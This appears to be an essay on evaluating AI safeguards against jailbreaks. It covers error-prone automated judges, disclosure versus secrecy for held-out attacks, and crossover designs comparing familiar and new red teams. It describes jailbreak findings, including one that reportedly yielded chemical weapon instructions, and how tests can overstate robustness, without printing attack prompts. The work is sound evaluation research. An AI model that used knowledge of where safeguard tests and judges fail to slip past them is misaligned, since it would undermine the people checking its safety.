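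*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that judges do vary in this way. The researchers collected replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, including plain requests, had people label 6,642 of them, and compared the labels with the verdicts of four automated judges. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did slightly better than chance on average, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the request. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests, but 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes all agreed on the wrong answer.

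The problem is probably smaller in ordinary testing, because the researchers labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. People considered only 1,437 of the flagged replies, or 22%, to be harmful. Because the researchers didn't label unflagged replies, the labels can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed.

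False alarms add up when an attacker makes many attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100. In one comparison, an attack that generates many slightly altered prompts appeared most successful, but it came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

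Their correction multiplies the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. For the unseen attack family on the crossword chatbot, precision is 34%, so the correction lowers the measured rate from 20.5% to 7%. This removes false alarms but does not add back the successes the judge missed, so the result is below the true rate of 10%.

Precision also falls when a model becomes safer, because with fewer real successes, a larger share of the flags are false alarms. Suppose the newspaper improves the chatbot again, and only 2% of attacks from the unseen family now succeed. A judge with the same error rates would measure 16.1%, and multiplying that by the old precision would give 5.5%, almost three times the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that corrections which reuse precision from another dataset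 are sensitive to this kind of change.

A better correction for a retest uses the judge's true and false positive rates:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives the correct 10% before the improvement and 2% after it. But evaluators need to estimate both error rates for each attack family and model version, so people must check some of the replies the judge cleared as well as those it flagged. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. If the judge is close to guessing, TPR and FPR are nearly equal and small errors in either can change the corrected rate greatly, so people have to read the replies themselves.

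### The case against keeping attacks secret

The main objection to holding out an attack is that nobody fixes the vulnerability while evaluators save the attack for a later test, and a criminal may discover it independently in the meantime. A prompt injection could then harm the agent's users, and an attack that unlocks help with weapons could harm anyone.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers need to be able to report any jailbreak quickly and safely, and that developers should fix it urgently. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year and grade each jailbreak's severity by a common standard. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and researchers could publish their findings after a limited period for repairs. The clearinghouse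 would also publish the number of jailbreaks found, their severity and how long each developer took to fix them.

| Option | Cost in safety | Cost in information |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the developer at once | Lowest, if the developer acts | The attack can no longer test for a general gain |
| Tell the developer after the retest | The attack keeps working during the delay | Little, if the developer does not discover the attack first |
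| Describe the family but keep the test cases | The developer can start a repair but may miss some variants | The cases test how well the repair covers this family, not unseen ones |
| Hold back only low-severity findings | Small, unless the same method also works on dangerous requests | The result may not apply to dangerous requests |
| Report to a clearinghouse | Low, because all affected developers can start repairs | The attack loses its value for testing any of them, but the public gets comparable figures |

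Immediate disclosure helps only if the developer responds. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with evidence that the model had given detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Confidentiality rules can also leave other companies exposed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require participants to keep their findings confidential, and it is unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks explicitly allows such warnings.

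In computer security, delayed disclosure usually means telling the affected companies about a flaw first and the public later. The CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, follows this practice. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. In a held-out test, the developer must wait too, so the usual argument for delay, that it gives the developer time to fix the flaw, doesn't apply.

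The harm from that delay depends on how long it lasts and how soon someone else would find the jailbreak. Keeping a jailbreak secret for a two-week retest is much easier to defend than saving it for the next model. If the jailbreak gives real help with weapons, even two weeks seems hard to justify, because a weapons attack can't be undone and evaluators can look for another test.

Describing the attack family to the developer is a reasonable compromise if evaluators mainly want to know whether a repair works beyond the reported prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly suggest that, after a repair or a reasonable waiting period, researchers could describe their work to the public in general terms without releasing full prompts or harmful outputs. But once a developer knows about an attack family, the remaining cases no longer represent attacks it has never seen.

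Holding back only low-severity findings may be less safe than it looks. A trick that reveals a crossword solution seems harmless, but it isn't a low-severity finding if it also gets instructions for making explosives from other chatbots. Evaluators would have to try each method on serious requests before deciding to withhold it. The methods they could still withhold would tend to be weaker, so testing with them could make a model's safeguards look stronger than they are.

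Evaluators can avoid much of this conflict by looking for the unseen attack after the developer has finished its repairs. The red team reports everything it finds on the first visit. When the new version is ready, the team develops an attack from another family, runs it on both versions and reports it immediately, so the developer waits days instead of months for the report. A clearinghouse could then pass the attack to other developers. This method requires continued access to the old version. The red team must also think of a family it missed the first time, which may be difficult for people with settled habits.

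## Comparing familiar testers with new ones

A new team might think of attacks that testers with settled habits may miss, so evaluators can bring one in and compare its results with the familiar team's. If the newspaper's crossword chatbot has become harder to break only for the testers whose reports the newspaper studied, the new team should find much less improvement.

### Two teams and two versions

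A full comparison requires both teams to attack both versions of the chatbot. This is a crossover design, like a medical trial in which each patient takes two treatments in turn. The teams get the same access, documents, time and list of requests, and one judge scores all the replies without knowing which team prompted them. The newspaper leaves both versions unchanged and sees no findings until both teams have finished.

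The order in which testers see the two versions matters because they learn as they go. If everyone began with the old version, they would bring more practice to the new one and make it look weaker than it is. Half of each team should therefore start with the new version. Giving each tester different requests for the two versions also helps. In OpenAI's bounty experiment, Guo and colleagues never gave a worker the same type of task twice, so workers couldn't reuse a task-specific trick on the next system.

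If the attack success rate falls more for the familiar team than for the new one, that is the sign of a tester-specific gain. Suppose the familiar team's rate, counted per attempt, falls from 50% to 10% and the new team's falls from 50% to 40%, the same figures as for the red team and the real attackers in the twenty-family model. The falls are 40 and 10 points, a difference of 30 points. A general gain would have lowered both rates by about the same amount.

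The familiar team may also remember which prompts worked on the old version. If replaying them raised its success rate on that version to 80%, its rate would fall by 70 points instead of 40 between versions. The difference between its fall and the new team's would double from 30 points to 60, although nothing about the new version had changed. Evaluators can keep reported prompts out of the comparison and replay them separately, but the familiar testers will still remember the ideas behind them.

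### How certain the 30 points are

Because both teams start at 50%, the simplest analysis sets the old version aside and compares 10% with 40% on the new one. If a team makes n independent attempts and succeeds at a rate p, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 100 attempts each, the range is 4–16% for the familiar team and 30–50% for the new one. The 30-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it looks conclusive.

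Attempts by the same tester are not independent, because a tester who finds a working trick will use it again and one with no good ideas will keep failing. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models from 324 crowdworkers. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some of them repeatedly filled in the blanks of one template.

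The within-tester correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. It is 0 if two attempts by one person are no more alike than attempts by different people, and 1 if all of a person's attempts have the same result. When each tester makes m attempts, the effective number of attempts is the total divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose each team has five testers who make 20 attempts each, and ρ is 0.2. The divisor is then 4.8, so each team's 100 attempts carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. The margin on the 30-point difference grows from 11 points to about 25. A stricter calculation that accounts for the small number of testers gives a margin of about 29 points, so the result barely rules out a difference of zero.

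The table shows what each team would gain from more testers or more attempts, with the same success rates and the same correlation.

| Testers per team | Attempts per tester | Total attempts per team | Equivalent independent attempts | Margin on the 30-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 21 | 25 points |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 23 | 24 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 25 | 23 points |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 42 | 17 points |
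| 20 | 5 | 100 | 56 | 15 points |

Giving the same five testers ten times as many attempts barely helps, because the extra attempts mostly provide more information about those five people. Twenty testers with five attempts each do much better for the same total number of attempts. But five attempts may be too few to find a difficult flaw, like the one in ChatGPT Agent that CAISI at first considered useless.

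The full comparison also has to account for uncertainty in the scores against the old version. Both teams scored 50%, but with five testers each, the margin of error on the difference between those scores is about 30 points, so one team could have been much better from the start. If a tester's skill against one version is unrelated to their skill against the other, the margin of error on the difference between the two teams' falls in score is about 39 points, which is larger than the difference itself.

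A good tester will probably do well against both versions, so subtracting each tester's result on one version from their result on the other removes some of the variation in skill. If testers' underlying success rates on the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error falls to about 30 points. The full comparison is more precise than the simple one only if the correlation exceeds about 0.76.

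All these figures assume that testers work alone. If teammates share a trick, their results are correlated, and a team of twenty may provide little more information than one person. Comparing one familiar team with one new team also can't show how familiar teams do in general, however many people are on each team.

### Other reasons for a gap

The newcomers may simply be better at breaking chatbots. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that human attackers range from highly skilled to largely inexperienced, so a group's average can make a system look safer than it is. Testing both teams on the old version provides a baseline, because teams that do equally well on it are less likely to differ in skill. But the old version must be hard to break. If a well-known public attack breaks it, as one broke AISI's model A, experts and beginners will both score near 100%, and their difference in skill will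 show only on the new version.

Drops in success rate are harder to compare when teams start from different baselines. A team whose rate falls from 60% to 20% loses 40 percentage points, and one whose rate falls from 30% to 10% loses 20, but both now succeed a third as often as before. Before seeing the results, evaluators should decide whether to compare percentage points or ratios.

They can also account for each tester's skill in the analysis. Let V be 1 for the new version and 0 for the old, and let T be 1 for a newcomer and 0 for a familiar tester. The success rate of tester i is then

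yᵢ = α + βV + γT + δVT + uᵢ,

where uᵢ is how far that tester is above or below their team's average. In the worked example, α is 50, β is −40, γ is 0 and δ is 30. The last number, δ, is the difference between the two falls. Ganguli and colleagues used a similar model, with a separate term for each crowdworker, to check whether a few unusually good or bad testers had produced their main results. The results held up.

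Random assignment controls for differences in skill more thoroughly. Before the first visit, evaluators could recruit one pool of testers, choose half at random to work with the developer and keep the other half away until the retest. Any later difference between the halves would come from chance or from the first half's work with the developer. But evaluators would have to plan a whole release ahead, and the developer would go without the second half's findings until the retest.

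Random assignment can't prevent the familiar half from learning about the system. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy guidance. This knowledge can hide a tester-specific gain, because it helps the familiar team while the developer's knowledge of the team's habits holds it back. It can also produce a misleading gap. If the newspaper replaced its filter with a completely different one, the familiar team would lose the advantage of knowing the old one, and its success rate might fall further than the newcomers' even if nobody at the newspaper had read the team's reports. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving both teams the same documents and allowing the newcomers time to study them.

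Other similarities between the teams can make a narrow gain look general. If both teams rely on published attacks and the developer has trained its model on those attacks, both teams' success rates may fall to 10% while a criminal with a private method still succeeds 40% of the time. The same can happen if the new testers learned their methods from the familiar team or took the same course. Similar success rates on the old version would not reveal the problem, since teams with similar methods should get similar results there anyway.

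Randomly splitting one pool of testers into familiar and new teams may make the teams more alike, because both halves are likely to have had similar training. Evaluators could recruit people from different backgrounds, such as academic researchers and competition winners, and divide each group at random between the two teams. In simulations with automated attackers, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that different instructions led to different attacks and revealed different harms. Both teams therefore need the same instructions, but narrow ones could push them towards the same few methods.

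A record of what the developer saw helps evaluators tell these explanations apart. It should list every report, transcript and public collection the developer had, with dates, and note which ones the developer used for training or filters. Evaluators can then sort the attacks in the crossover by whether the developer had seen the attack family. If the familiar team does badly with the families it had reported but matches the newcomers with the rest, the most likely explanation is that the developer has learned its habits. If the newcomers do better even with the same families, they may be more skilled. If neither team tried an unseen family, equal falls in their success rates are weak evidence of a general improvement, and both teams should also run a held-out attack.

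Only the developer can supply a complete record, and OpenAI's public account of the AISI work leaves out some of these details.

### Tests that used part of the design

Published evaluations seem to have used only parts of this design, though a private or little-known test may have used all of it. The closest precedent is *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The researchers trained a classifier to block story endings in which a character gets hurt. They paid contractors to write harmful endings that the classifier would miss, retrained it on those endings, and had contractors attack both the original and retrained versions.

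Each day, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a version of the classifier without revealing which. With a tool that suggested word changes, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find an ending that fooled the original classifier and 26 minutes to find one that fooled the final classifier. Without the tool, they took 20 minutes for the original and 44 for the final. But the final classifier had trained on attacks made with and without the tool, and the study had no team of newcomers, so the increase could be a general gain or one limited to these contractors' methods. Ziegler and colleagues also acknowledge that spending a whole day on one version gave contractors time to learn tricks that worked only on that version.

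Ganguli and colleagues also assigned crowdworkers to models at random without telling them which model they had. Some models had learned from attacks that the crowdworkers had made on an earlier model. The public dataset gives each worker an anonymous number, so researchers could check whether the workers who supplied most of that training material did worse against the later models than everyone else. The check would be imperfect because those workers had also practiced the most.

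Hiding a model's identity doesn't always work. *ASTRA* (2025) describes an automated red-teaming system that faced the same developers in two rounds of a tournament. The red team compared the standard wording of the systems' refusals to match them across the two rounds. Testers in a crossover could easily recognise an old version the same way.

Evaluators can also test whether attacks that succeed on one version of a model work on another. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), 40 red-teamers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five settings, which differed in how much computing the model used to reason before answering. The researchers collected 20 successful prompts at each setting and tried them on the other four. Evaluators could likewise take the newcomers' successful attacks on a new version and try them on the old one. If most of them also worked on the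 old version, the developer's repairs had probably missed those weaknesses. If they worked only on the new version, the repairs might have created the weaknesses.

### What evaluators should report

In May 2026, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* set out what outside evaluators should disclose. Evaluators testing safeguards should describe the behaviour they tested for, the exact safeguards in place, how they developed their attacks, the budget, and the harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to tools). Evaluators making a comparison should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed.

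A crossover both tests safeguards and compares teams, and these two purposes can require different choices. The guidance recommends testing safeguards with the strongest attack that the relevant adversary could realistically mount. For GPT-5.5, AISI built a custom harness that reapplied its jailbreak at every turn of a conversation. If only the familiar team had a tool like that, part of the gap between the teams' results would come from the tool. Evaluators could run one round in which both teams use the same tools, then another in which each team uses whatever it likes.

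Unequal budgets could also easily distort a comparison between teams. OpenAI cites an AISI test of hacking ability in which a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process and produce improved its performance by up to 59%. That test did not measure safeguards, but automated attackers may benefit from larger budgets too.

The guidance also praises METR for re-evaluating models after it changed its tasks and software. Evaluators have the same reason to attack the old chatbot again during the retest instead of reusing the familiar team's original score.

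The main omission for this comparison is the testers' history with the developer. OpenAI asks evaluators to check whether test tasks or close variants appeared in a model's training data, but it does not ask them to state how long the testers have worked with the developer or which of their earlier attacks the developer has studied. Both facts would help readers judge whether a better result might hold only against those testers.

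### Rotating the testers

Evaluators could also replace their testers regularly. A developer that doesn't know who will test its next model has to prepare for a wider range of attacks, as it would for the secret tests in Lazear's theory. But new testers know less about the system, and according to OpenAI and Anthropic, that knowledge is what makes returning testers so useful.

New testers are at the greatest disadvantage when time is short. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Suppose a newcomer needs four days to learn how a system works. That leaves 17 days for attacks in a three-week test, but only one in a five-day test.

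Replacing every tester would also make successive results harder to compare. If one team breaks the old version 50% of the time and a completely different team breaks the new version 10% of the time, the second team may just be less skilled. Some testers need to stay long enough to attack both versions.

A red team can become less predictable by changing its methods, without replacing anybody. Between the two tournament rounds, the red team in *ASTRA* changed how it searched for attacks. Against one developer, its success rate on requests for software security advice rose from 22% to more than 90%. On a second task, writing secure code, its success against the same developer fell by about 20%. The developer may also have changed its system between rounds, so the new method may not account for all of either change. Still, the large rise suggests that a developer's strong result against a familiar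 team may not last once the team changes its methods.

The success rate alone doesn't show whether testers are changing their methods. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for also tracking the distribution of attacks. A team that keeps using the same four attack families has a problem, whether or not its members are new.

Mixed teams are a sensible compromise. A team of ten could keep five people at each release and replace five. The two groups would first work separately so that evaluators could compare their results. They would then work together so that the veterans could use their knowledge of the system to help the newcomers develop their ideas. The newcomers could serve as the familiar group at the next release. With only five people in each group, one comparison would be very uncertain, but evaluators could combine the results from several releases.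 With four releases a year, they would need 20 recruits annually, who may be hard to find in such a small field.

### Who has time for four rounds

The crossover needs four rounds, while an ordinary retest needs only one, in which the familiar team attacks the new version. According to Axios, testers often share a single connection to a model with strict limits on its use, and rising computing costs make large tests harder to afford. Two teams sharing a connection would each get fewer attempts, and a team that started late might have little of the allowance left. The developer would also have to keep the old version running with its original filters.

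Outside evaluators can't insist on any of this. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes a lopsided relationship and potential conflicts of interest. A crossover would strain that relationship because it could show that much of a developer's published improvement holds only against one team. It could also embarrass the familiar team by showing that its tests had become predictable. Ideally, then, a third organisation should run the comparison and analyse the results.

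Evaluators' access may improve, since six companies signed a White House document in September 2026 that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. But according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it is still unclear who will pay these evaluators and how much access they will get.

Some of the work could cost less if outsiders reviewed existing tests instead of repeating them. OpenAI took this approach with a costly test of its open-weight gpt-oss models, asking outside assessors to review its methods and results. Reviewers could likewise examine the record of what a developer had learned from its testers, but they would still need new testers to find out which other attacks work.

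If evaluators can run only one extra round before the release, the newcomers should attack the new version, because a tester-specific gain there would leave people exposed. The two rounds on the old version could wait until after the release, provided that the developer has kept the old version and left the new one unchanged. The full result would come too late to influence that launch but would be available before the next one.
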